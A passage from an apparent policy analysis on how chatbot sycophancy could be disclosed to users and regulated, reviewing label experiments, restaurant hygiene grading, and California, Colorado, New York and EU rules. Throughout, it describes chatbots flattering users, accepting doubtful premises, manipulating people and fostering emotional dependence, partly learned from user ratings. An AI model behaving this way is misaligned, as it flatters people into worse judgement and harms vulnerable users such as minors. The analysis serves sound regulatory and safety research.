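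But the chatbot still had half its persuasive effect on people who had read that it would try to change their minds. Only 79% of them correctly recalled the intent disclosure afterwards. The experiment measured only how far people's views moved, so it doesn't show whether their new views were better founded. Someone who learns that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may discount its accurate claims along with its misleading ones.

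### Why the comparison does not settle the question

The experiments differed in too many ways to show that users benefit from design disclosure and ignore behavioural disclosure.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user's own conflict | An assigned policy |
| Most detailed disclosure | A general warning about sycophancy and its harms | The chatbot's goal, position, method and instructions |
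| Format | Banner | Card for at least ten seconds, then banner |
| Effect on views of the chatbot | Less trusted and less objective | Colder and more manipulative |
| Effect on the user's own view | No reliable change | Attitude change cut by half |
| Measured rate shown? | No | No |

People can probably resist an argument about policy more easily than reassurance about themselves. Participants in the policy experiment rated the importance of their assigned issue below 45 out of 100 on average, so most had little at stake. The people discussing their own conflicts may have badly wanted to believe what they were told.

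The intent disclosure was also much more specific. Users who read that a chatbot will argue for a flat tax know which claims to discount. If they read that it "may" validate them wrongly, they still have to decide whether it is doing so now, and many will decide that it is right in their case.

The intent disclosure counts as design disclosure because it quoted the system prompt, but a campaign's instruction is unusually easy to understand. A training objective is harder to use, because users who read that a company trains on thumbs-up ratings don't learn what the chatbot will try to do in their conversation. If a chatbot learned to flatter during training, the company may have no instruction to quote.

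Neither experiment tested behavioural disclosure as a company would publish it. The sycophancy warning described a behaviour but gave no rate and no comparison with other chatbots, so people couldn't tell how common the problem was or whether another chatbot would be better.

A better comparison would be easy to run because Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot had a relevant instruction. Researchers could repeat the experiment and tell one group, "This chatbot is instructed to treat whatever you did as justified." Another group could see how often the chatbot had sided with users in tests, and a third could see both. About 700 people per group, the number Ibrahim and colleagues recruited, would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15. Testing the disclosure of training objectives would require a different chatbot, one that had learned to flatter from its reward signals.

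### Has anyone shown users a rate?

No published experiment seems to have shown users a chatbot's measured rate of sycophancy, a grade based on that rate, or a ranking of chatbots. The closest studies either showed users something else or measured sycophancy without telling users the result.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) had people evaluate a sample conversation with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a percentage showing how confident the chatbot was that its answer was correct. Because the percentage applies to a single answer, a person can use it to decide whether to check that answer. A rate of sycophancy is more useful for choosing between products.

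Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that flags problems in a chatbot's replies. After each exchange, a language model checks the conversation for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery. By default, this model comes from a different company than the chatbot. If it finds a problem, a small marker appears under the reply, and the user can click it to see an explanation and the relevant passage. In a two-week study, nearly all 45 participants reported being more aware of potential harms from AI, but this did not necessarily lead to noticeable changes in behaviour. One participant did report putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how many replies were flattering.

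These flags are more specific than a permanent banner because they point to a particular sentence. Even so, the behavioural results were unclear, which is a reason not to expect much from a percentage on a settings page, though 45 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares chatbots' sycophancy on benchmarks with how users perceive them and how well they complete tasks. Such research can help identify which rates are worth showing to users, but it does not test the effect of showing them.

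### How comparison can change companies

Disclosure can also help people who never read it, if it leads companies to change their products. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 policies of "targeted transparency", in which a government requires organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose, such as safer cars or cleaner factories. The policies work through a cycle in which users learn something new and change their choices, and the organisations notice and improve what they offer. A policy can have effects without achieving its purpose, for instance if shoppers switch products but public health stays the same.

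Fung and colleagues found that people use new information only if it is valuable to them, easy to understand, and available where and when they make a decision. US employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the content. Many also had little chance of changing jobs or persuading managers to use other chemicals. The colour-coded terrorism alerts of 2002 were simple, but people didn't know what the threat was or what to do about it. A banner that warns of possible sycophancy has a similar weakness if it doesn't suggest what to do.

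Organisations must be able to notice and understand how users react. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, use hospitals as an example of failure. American states required reports on medical errors, but surveys suggested that most patients ignored hospital report cards and relied on their doctors, family and friends. Hospitals therefore had little reason to fear that the reports would drive patients away.

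Disclosure can influence companies even if few users read the data. Few people applying for a mortgage look up a bank's record of lending by race and income, but community groups in the United States used these records to put pressure on banks. The banks were most responsive when they wanted to merge, because regulators then reviewed their lending. Journalists, schools and consumer organisations could use data about chatbots to put similar pressure on the companies that make them. Companies may also act before any customer does, because a company that expects to come last in a published ranking has a reason to retrain its chatbot.

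### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success of this kind began in November 1997, when a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county started issuing grade cards based on inspection scores out of 100: A for at least 90, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Restaurants had to display the card where customers could see it, although cities within the county could decide whether and when to adopt this rule.

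*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with tax records. Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once display was mandatory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Where display was voluntary, they rose by 3.25 points, but restaurants there may have expected display to become mandatory.

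The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 over three years, but the county changed its scoring rules twice in that time. Jin and Leslie attributed about 10 of the 15 points to the new rules rather than to actual improvement. Changing the grader can distort a chatbot's published rate of sycophancy in the same way.

Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. This was evidence that diners were safer and kitchens were actually cleaner, because higher scores alone could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient once a low grade could hurt a business.

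The hospital result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak, probably caused mainly by eggs from a single ranch, had struck Southern California before the grade cards were introduced. Cases were already falling across the region. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in Orange County, which had no grades, and by about 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, they found similar apparent effects of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

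In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019), Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion. They wrote that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That may partly explain the result, but it can't explain why salmonella was already falling before 1998. The evidence that the cards prevented illness is therefore weak.

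Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores or offer evidence against them. But without the hospital result, it is harder to rule out lenient inspectors as an explanation for the scores. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* also describes grade inflation in San Diego and unreliable grades in New York. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. Some of that rise may reflect cleaner kitchens, but an A is less useful for choosing between restaurants when most of them have one.

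The Los Angeles cards, Fung and colleagues' best example of effective disclosure, are now less convincing. They still support the claim that customers respond to a simple grade in the right place, but they are no longer good evidence that this response made customers healthier. Chatbot labels would eventually need similar evidence that they benefit users.

### Would chatbot companies respond?

Chatbot users often like being flattered. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. If a label showed that one chatbot agreed with users more than its rivals, some people might choose it for that reason.

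The warnings in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did make people slightly less inclined to return. So a label that fails to protect users' judgement could still drive customers away, though probably too few to remove the commercial advantage of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, sycophancy raised people's likelihood of returning by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The larger of the two reductions from the warnings, 0.15 standard deviations, can't be more than about 0.45 points on such a scale. Both studies measured what people said they would do, whereas Jin and Leslie had tax records.

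In other respects, chatbot companies are well placed to respond. A chatbot company can change a system prompt in an evening, whereas carmakers often needed three to four years to redesign a model with a poor safety rating. It can also test whether a label makes users leave by showing the label to only some of them. In the experiment on persuasion, people held the campaign responsible for its chatbot's hidden aim, so a company may fear for its reputation even if few users switch.

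### What a usable label would say

A label for choosing a chatbot belongs where people make that choice, such as an app store, a sign-up page or the settings that a parent opens for a child. It should describe a behaviour that people would object to. "Sycophancy rate: 30%" means little to most users, and "agrees with you" may sound like praise. A test that presents the same quarrel from each side, as *ELEPHANT* does, produces a result that is easier to grasp. With invented figures, the label might read:

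> In 30 of 100 quarrels, this chatbot told each person separately that they were not at fault. Five other popular chatbots did so in 12 to 55. An outside laboratory ran the test in November 2026, using the free app, and the full results are available. In training, we reward answers that users are likely to give a thumbs-up.

If the system prompt contained a relevant instruction, such as to take the user's side, the label should quote it first. This kind of information worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The line about training is a weaker substitute, because users can't learn from it what the chatbot will try to do in a given conversation. It may be more useful to journalists and consumer groups.

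A second, shorter notice could appear when a user asks for advice about a conflict: "This chatbot has heard only your side. In tests, it often sided with the other person too when it heard theirs." This is more specific than the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, and users can act on it by describing the conflict as the other person would and comparing the replies. It may also make the risk feel more personal. But users would feel just as understood, so if flattery works through that feeling, the notice may fail as the warnings did. The researchers recommend improving the chatbot, for example by having it ask questions before it validates anyone.

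Neither experiment gives a reason to expect that the words "this is AI" help in a chat that people have opened themselves. Where the law requires those words, as in the EU, they should not replace more useful information. The label should also be short, since a fifth of people who saw the intent disclosure failed to recall it minutes later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it, which is a reason to show the notice only in relevant conversations rather than as a permanent banner.

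A letter grade would be quicker to read than a rate. Fung and colleagues find that grades work when people trust whoever awards them and experts agree on what to measure, but experts disagree about much of the definition of sycophancy. Grades also exaggerate small differences. Two chatbots with rates of 9% and 12% may differ only by chance, but a boundary at 10% would give them different grades.

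A simple alert for the worst performers may be a reasonable compromise. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurant listings on the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. Adding an alert only to the pages of restaurants with poor scores reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

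Researchers should test such a label with both good and bad results before anyone adopts it. A user who reads that a chatbot sided with both people in only 5 of 100 quarrels may trust it more, and so be less careful when it is wrong. The test should therefore measure how strongly people feel they were right and whether they make amends, as well as which chatbot they choose.

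## What regulators can enforce

A label works only if users or companies respond to it, but a regulator can act even if they ignore it. To do so, the regulator has to prove that a company broke a rule. The rule's wording determines whether the proof has to come from the chatbot's behaviour, its design or the company's records.

### Purpose, effect and process

A rule about purpose prohibits doing something for a certain reason, such as training a chatbot to flatter teenagers so that they chat for longer. An official has to prove the reason, usually from emails, launch records or reward signals. A rule about effect prohibits a result whatever the reason, so the official needs measurements of that result. A rule about process requires a company to take certain steps, such as testing for flattery before a launch, and the official checks whether the company took them.

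In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that rules on results, called performance-based regulation, work well when officials can measure those results reliably and at reasonable cost. If they can't, and companies differ too much for one prescribed method to suit them all, requiring each company to study its own risks and plan how to manage them may work better. This approach is called management-based regulation. In food safety, one of their examples, inspectors can't test every fish for bacteria, so processors have to identify where contamination could occur, set controls there and keep records.

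Chatbots fit this description fairly well. Officials can measure flattery, but experts disagree about what counts. A homework helper and a virtual boyfriend also need different safeguards. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum recommended management-based rules for AI, largely because AI systems and their uses vary so much.

Rules about a company's purpose come from an older legal tradition, in which blame depends on intent. They give companies a reason not to put discussions of retaining users in writing. Rules about a chatbot's effects give companies a reason not to measure those effects, if only the companies can measure them. Rules about process can require companies to keep records and take measurements, but a company may comply and still release a bad chatbot.

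| | What an official must prove | Most useful evidence | How a company might avoid blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the company acted | Reward signals, launch records, emails | Write little down |
| Effect | That the result occurred and the chatbot caused it | Test rates, deployment rates, experiments | Improve only the measured rate |
| Process | That the company omitted a required step or did it badly | Test plans, results, audit reports | Do the minimum and document it well |

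"Effect" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to what the chatbot says, how long users stay, or what users decide to do. A published rate of flattery is direct evidence only of what the chatbot says.

### California's change of definition

California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, protects people under 18 who use companion chatbots. The state defines companion chatbots broadly, as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. The law is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027.

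An earlier version, from June, prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), "sycophantic" meant validating a user's preferences or desires with "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A response was excessively sycophantic if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The drafters took that wording from the definition of dark patterns in California's privacy law.

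To prove a violation of that version, an official would have needed more than a measure of how often the chatbot was sycophantic. The official would have had to connect the chatbot's validation of users to engagement, either with documents showing that the company wanted longer conversations or with an experiment showing that users stayed longer with a more flattering chatbot. The official would also have needed separate evidence about autonomy.

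The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains neither definition. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The reason for the praise and its effect on engagement no longer matter. An official can start with the chatbot's replies and ask what would have been proportionate.

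The enacted wording makes violations easier to prove but covers less behaviour. Calling an average school essay a masterpiece is clearly excessive praise. But a chatbot can also accept a teenager's claim that her friends all secretly hate her, and help her plan how to drop them, without praising anyone. The June definition referred to validation, so it might have covered that reply. GPT-5 praised users less than GPT-4o did but often accepted doubtful premises, so a company could comply with the enacted wording while leaving much of its chatbot's sycophancy in place.

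The same list also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

The law requires the company to take "reasonable measures", so one gushing reply does not by itself violate it. An official also has to show that the company did too little to prevent the reply. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

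### What California's risk assessments and audits will contain

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must document a risk assessment. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm", describe the methods and cite the public benchmarks the company consulted. A company that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests.

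The covered harms are physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. Flattery is not listed, but a company that has studied it as a possible cause of severe emotional harm would have to include its results. If a company has never measured flattery, it might have nothing to report, and the word "any" makes it unclear whether the law requires it to start measuring.

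The June version also required companies to consider data from actual use, but the enacted list leaves this out. A company can therefore base its assessment on test rates, even if it has rates from actual use that look worse.

| | June 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, with the first generally due by 2029 |
| Full audit report | Sent to the Attorney General | Available to the Attorney General on request, "for cause" |
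| Access for researchers | Audit reports under confidentiality agreements, and anonymised data | None |
| Public reporting on audits | Annual report by the Attorney General | High-level summary by the company |

The committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) describes an even earlier text, in a parallel bill, that would have let child safety organisations see audit reports too.

The auditor checks whether the company has set up policies to comply with the law and followed them. The report must describe the tests the company used to find out whether its safeguards work. The audit therefore mainly examines process, although a careful auditor could notice that a safeguard against flattery had no measurable effect. The company must order an extra audit before releasing a major update if its own risk assessment shows a higher risk to children, so it has an incentive not to find a higher risk.

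Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need audits until 2032. This protects small companies from the cost, but it probably also exempts most specialist companion apps, including some that pressed users to stay in the farewell tests by De Freitas and colleagues. The law contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same timetable and confidentiality rules, and a separate bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies.

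### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving minors responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law proposed detailed rules for applying the act in its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*.

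Sycophancy appears in Rule 8, which concerns which services the act covers. Some exemptions depend on whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship". One factor in deciding this is whether the service's training, production and deployment "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address" sycophantic behaviour. Officials could therefore treat a chatbot as "designed" for companionship partly because its developers neglected sycophancy. To apply this factor, they would need to know how the company trained the chatbot and what the company did when tests revealed sycophancy.

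Rule 11 sets out companies' duties to minors. The act prohibits giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with intent to increase engagement. Intent is difficult to prove, so the draft allows officials to consider whether the rewards lengthened sessions or made minors return more often. These effects are reasonable evidence of intent if the company saw them and kept the feature, but weaker evidence if it never checked for them, since many features that people enjoy also make them stay longer.

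For emotional dependence, the rule relies mainly on process. Officials would consider whether the company regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, monitored the chatbot in use, fixed weaknesses promptly, and made sure that the safeguards still worked after updates. The draft lists behaviours to test for, including:

- encouraging a minor to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults;
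- asking a minor to keep conversations secret;
- implying that only the chatbot can understand or care for the minor;
- expressing loneliness, guilt or abandonment to keep the conversation going.

A tester could turn each of these into prompts fairly easily. The farewell tests already cover most of the last one. Flattery isn't on this list, so a chatbot that praised every poem but never discouraged a teenager from seeing friends would probably comply.

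The act also requires companies to send the Attorney General an annual report, described in Rule 13. A company would have to report the number of referrals to crisis services, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that involved a real risk of suicide or self-harm. Officials could use these figures to calculate the referral rate and the number of false alarms. The company would also have to report how often it misjudged users' ages and how many times minors encountered sexual content.

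For emotional dependence, the company would only have to describe its methods in general terms. The omission of test results is surprising, because the company should have them under Rule 11. The act lets the Attorney General require "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability of implemented safeguards". The final rules could therefore require a test rate for each behaviour on the list, along with the number of prompts and the grader's error rates. The date of the first report also needs correcting, because the August draft makes the report due by 1 July 2027 but has it cover all of 2027.

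The state released a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final rules only shortly before they take effect. He also quoted the covering letter, in which the state promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Officials may therefore look for evidence of intent first, even where the rules don't require it.

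### Foreseeable capability and flat bans

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Most of the laws with special rules for minors require reasonable measures against certain outputs. Connecticut instead prohibits offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions.

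A low failure rate is a poor defence under such a rule. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking encouraged harmful dependency or manipulated users in about one in 3,100 responses. If Connecticut's list covers that behaviour, the figure shows that the model is capable of it, and the risk has been foreseeable at least since OpenAI published the figure. A company that measures rare failures carefully therefore produces evidence against itself that a test of only 200 replies might miss.

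In 2025, the California legislature passed a bill with a similar standard, AB 1064, which would have prohibited offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products. The concern is reasonable, since almost any language model can occasionally produce almost any sentence. Courts could avoid that outcome by reading "reasonably foreseeable" to exclude very remote risks, but then they would need to decide how low a risk must be to be excluded.

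New York's S9051B bans chatbots from flattering minors, starting in January 2027. To enforce the ban, regulators need evidence of what a chatbot said, and a company's good intentions don't change whether its chatbot flattered a minor. They also need a way to distinguish flattery from ordinary encouragement, such as telling a nervous ten-year-old that her first story is lovely.

### The European Union

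The EU's AI Act lets regulators rely on either purpose or effect. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. It also prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, with the same objective or effect. According to a recital in the act's explanatory preamble, the provider need not have intended to cause significant harm.

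This would help if a chatbot had learned from users' ratings to manipulate people, even though nobody at the company wanted it to. But both prohibitions also require that the distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to make amends after a quarrel, but few regulators would call that significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded a seriously ill user to stop treatment would be a much stronger case.

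Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Officials can check this by opening the app. However, such notices had no detectable benefit in the warning-label experiments, and the duty doesn't require providers to disclose anything about flattery or training objectives.

Article 53 is more relevant to design disclosure. It requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. An annex lists the required contents, including the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The documentation must also cover testing and evaluation results. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for this information.

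The AI Office could therefore ask whether a company trained a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the article doesn't prohibit such training or limit flattery, so a truthful answer would rarely prove a violation by itself. The documentation also describes the model, not the finished product. The public gets a summary of the training content, which would contain little about reward signals.

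### Inquiries in the United States

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, and how they test for and monitor harm before and after release. The questions therefore covered both design and behaviour.

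The FTC sent the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of an offence. It can compel companies to hand over information that they would never publish, but such studies are slow. The FTC sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024. If a chatbot study took as long, most people would have stopped using the products it described by the time it was published.

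The FTC can also act against a company that misleads consumers, even unintentionally. OpenAI has promised that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If its launch records showed that it had chosen a model because people used it for longer, the FTC could base a case on that promise. A high rate of engagement-seeking in ChatGPT's responses would justify asking for those records but would not prove that the promise was false.

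State attorneys general have asked for much more openness than any of these laws require. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to major AI developers that sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns. The California committee's analysis lists most of their demands. They asked companies to:

- test for harmful sycophancy before release, and publish the results before the rollout;
- separate decisions about safety from efforts to increase revenue;
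- publicise the specific changes they make to training data and tests after finding a problem;
- let independent researchers evaluate models before release and publish without the company's approval;
- display a permanent warning on the screen where users type.

A letter's demands create new legal duties only if lawmakers enact them. The committee quoted the letter to explain the risks of sycophancy, and Adam's Law has counterparts to several of its demands, mostly those about what companies must do, including independent audits, risk assessments and a way to report incidents. The law omits the demands that would have let outsiders check the results. It does not require companies to publish test results or changes to training data, or give researchers the right to test models before release.

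### One chatbot under three rules

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $800 million offers teenagers a chatbot as a study companion. An outside laboratory gives the chatbot 500 pieces of average schoolwork. A panel of teachers judges that it praised 200 of them, or 40%, far more than they deserved. Human tutors did so for 6% of the same work. There is no mention of a plan to increase engagement in the company's records. The company rewarded the model for answers that paid raters preferred and never tested it for flattery.

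Three simplified rules address excessive praise. The first prohibits excessive praise intended to increase engagement. The second prohibits excessive praise that increases engagement, as in half of California's June definition. The third, which California enacted, requires reasonable measures against excessive praise.

Under the purpose rule, the official will probably lose. Paid raters can reward flattery even when nobody cares about retention, so the 40% rate is weak evidence of a motive. Colorado's draft allows the argument, for points and rewards, that a company must have intended an effect it could see. The official could argue the same here, but the company apparently never checked for the effect.

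Enforcing the effect rule requires a comparison. If the company had released a less flattering version to some users, the official could check whether those users used the chatbot less. Without such a test, the official would have to pay for an experiment or rely on studies of other chatbots, which don't establish what happened with this one.

The process rule gives the official the best chance. The company took no measures against flattery, although researchers had been publishing about the problem for years. The high rate shows that the omission mattered. If the official could show that 1,000 children were affected, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $5 million. The law doesn't define when a child counts as affected, so the company would dispute that number.

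The outcome would be less clear if the company had tested for flattery, retrained the model twice and still released it with a 40% rate. The company could document the measures it had taken. The official would have to argue that no reasonable company would have stopped there, and the 6% rate for human tutors would support that argument.

In the reverse case, a manager writes that students who get lots of praise come back more often, and the team adds a reward for replies that are followed by a visit the next day. The added reward has little influence because a stronger reward for accurate feedback outweighs it. The laboratory finds excessive praise in 5% of replies, about the same as for tutors, and students use the chatbot no more than before.

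| | High rate, no sign of intent | Low rate, clear intent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose rule | Probably no violation | Strong evidence of motive, but little prohibited praise |
| Effect rule | Violation if an experiment shows more engagement | No violation |
| Process rule | Probable violation | Depends on whether the accuracy reward counts as a reasonable measure |

The purpose rule is now the official's most promising option, especially if it also covers attempts. Under California's law, the company might argue that its reward for accuracy was a reasonable measure. If a court disagreed, it could treat the violation as intentional and triple the maximum penalty per child, but few children would have been affected. The effect rule would let the company continue until a later update made its reward for return visits effective. Officials should therefore want to see reward signals even when the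 current rate looks good.

Neither version of the case would probably violate Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, since overpraising homework rarely causes significant harm. In Colorado, the company's neglect of sycophancy might help bring the chatbot within the state's act, but the official would then need evidence of emotional dependence or isolation, not just praise.

The two cases suggest combining the rules. A law could require companies to measure flattery and act on the results, with a higher penalty for companies that caused the flattery deliberately. California law already includes most of this, but it doesn't clearly require companies to measure flattery.

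### Public or confidential reporting

Most of the information these laws require will stay private. In California, companies don't have to publish their risk assessments. They must publish a child safety policy with a high-level description of their measures, including those against flattery. Later, they must also publish a high-level summary of each audit, but neither document has to include a rate.

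The full audit report is confidential when the Attorney General receives it, though officials may use it for enforcement. The company can redact trade secrets and private information first, as long as it explains why. It can also make auditors read documents at its offices and restrict their notes. The legislature said this confidentiality was necessary to protect companies' proprietary information.

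Confidentiality has advantages beyond protecting trade secrets. Staff may describe a problem more frankly if they don't expect their words to be made public. An auditor can examine individual conversations, which nobody should publish. Officials can also get exact reward weights and internal objections to a launch, which a case about purpose would depend on.

Confidential reports help only if someone reads them critically. California's Attorney General needs cause to request the full report, but the evidence of that cause may be in the report itself. Until they obtain it, officials have complaints from the public and a summary that the company prepares. Under one version of the audit section, the auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, but the company officer who vouches for the summary does not have to. A summary could accurately report that the company "tests for excessive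 praise" and omit that the chatbot failed 40% of the tests.

Publishing the figures would let others help with enforcement. A researcher could repeat a published test and find a very different rate, or a journalist could notice that one company's rate had doubled since the previous update. Either finding would give the Attorney General cause to request the report. California already applies this reasoning to another risk. From July 2027, companies must report certain information about users' suicidal thoughts to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from the reports on its website.

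If results are published, a company that tests honestly may look worse than one that uses easy prompts. Mandatory public reports may also face constitutional challenges. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A measured rate of excessive praise is more factual than a company's definition of hate speech, but deciding what counts as "excessive" still involves judgement.

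On balance, the law should make test rates and methods public, and keep conversations, exact weights and internal emails confidential. Officials and auditors should be free to publish a plain conclusion about the confidential records, such as whether the company rewarded return visits. The public could then learn whether a company kept its promise without seeing its training recipe.

### Vague terms and the cost of compliance

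Industry groups object that companies can't comply with rules they can't interpret. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, asked Colorado for "objective chatbot safety criteria". The complaint has merit because California's law does not define when praise becomes disproportionate.

Parents who campaign for stronger laws also dislike the phrase "reasonable measures", but for the opposite reason. They think it is too weak and leaves too much to technology companies (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*).

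Regulators could publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, require new prompts for each test, and treat a high rate of excessive praise as a reason to investigate. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* explains that the state wants to clarify how it will judge companies while leaving them flexibility. Examples would serve that aim better than a numerical limit, such as allowing excessive praise in no more than 10% of replies to a fixed set of prompts. A limit would at first satisfy companies, which would know what to aim for, and parents, who would have a standard to hold companies to, but it would encourage training to the test and overcorrection.

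Rules about what a chatbot may say can also raise free speech objections in the United States. The California committee's staff argued that the First Amendment does not protect an AI system "operating on its own", but acknowledged that courts are only beginning to consider the question. After a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI died by suicide, a judge let a lawsuit against the company proceed despite its free speech defence. The parties then settled, so the case left no authoritative ruling.

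The other main objection is cost. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. In California, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the proposed duties overly prescriptive and burdensome. A group representing startups said the duties would cost small companies disproportionately more.

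Testing for flattery doesn't have to be expensive. If three people each spend three minutes judging each of 600 replies to check an automated grader, the work takes 90 hours, or $9,000 at $100 an hour. That is less than California's maximum penalty for negligence affecting two children. Independent audits, age checks and parental controls will cost far more. A small company could reasonably be exempt from the audit and still have to run the test, but California's exemption doesn't distinguish between companies with harmless chatbots and those with manipulative ones.

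Crenshaw is right that Colorado's promise to focus on egregious and intentional violations gives companies little to plan with, because the promise isn't binding and the state has not said what "egregious" means. He proposes writing the promise into the rules and giving companies notice and a chance to correct a violation before they face a penalty. That would be fair if flattery rose unexpectedly after an update, because the company could restore the old model within days. It would be too lenient for a company that had seen the rise in its own tests and launched anyway. Officials would need the dated test results and the record of the launch decision to tell the two cases apart.
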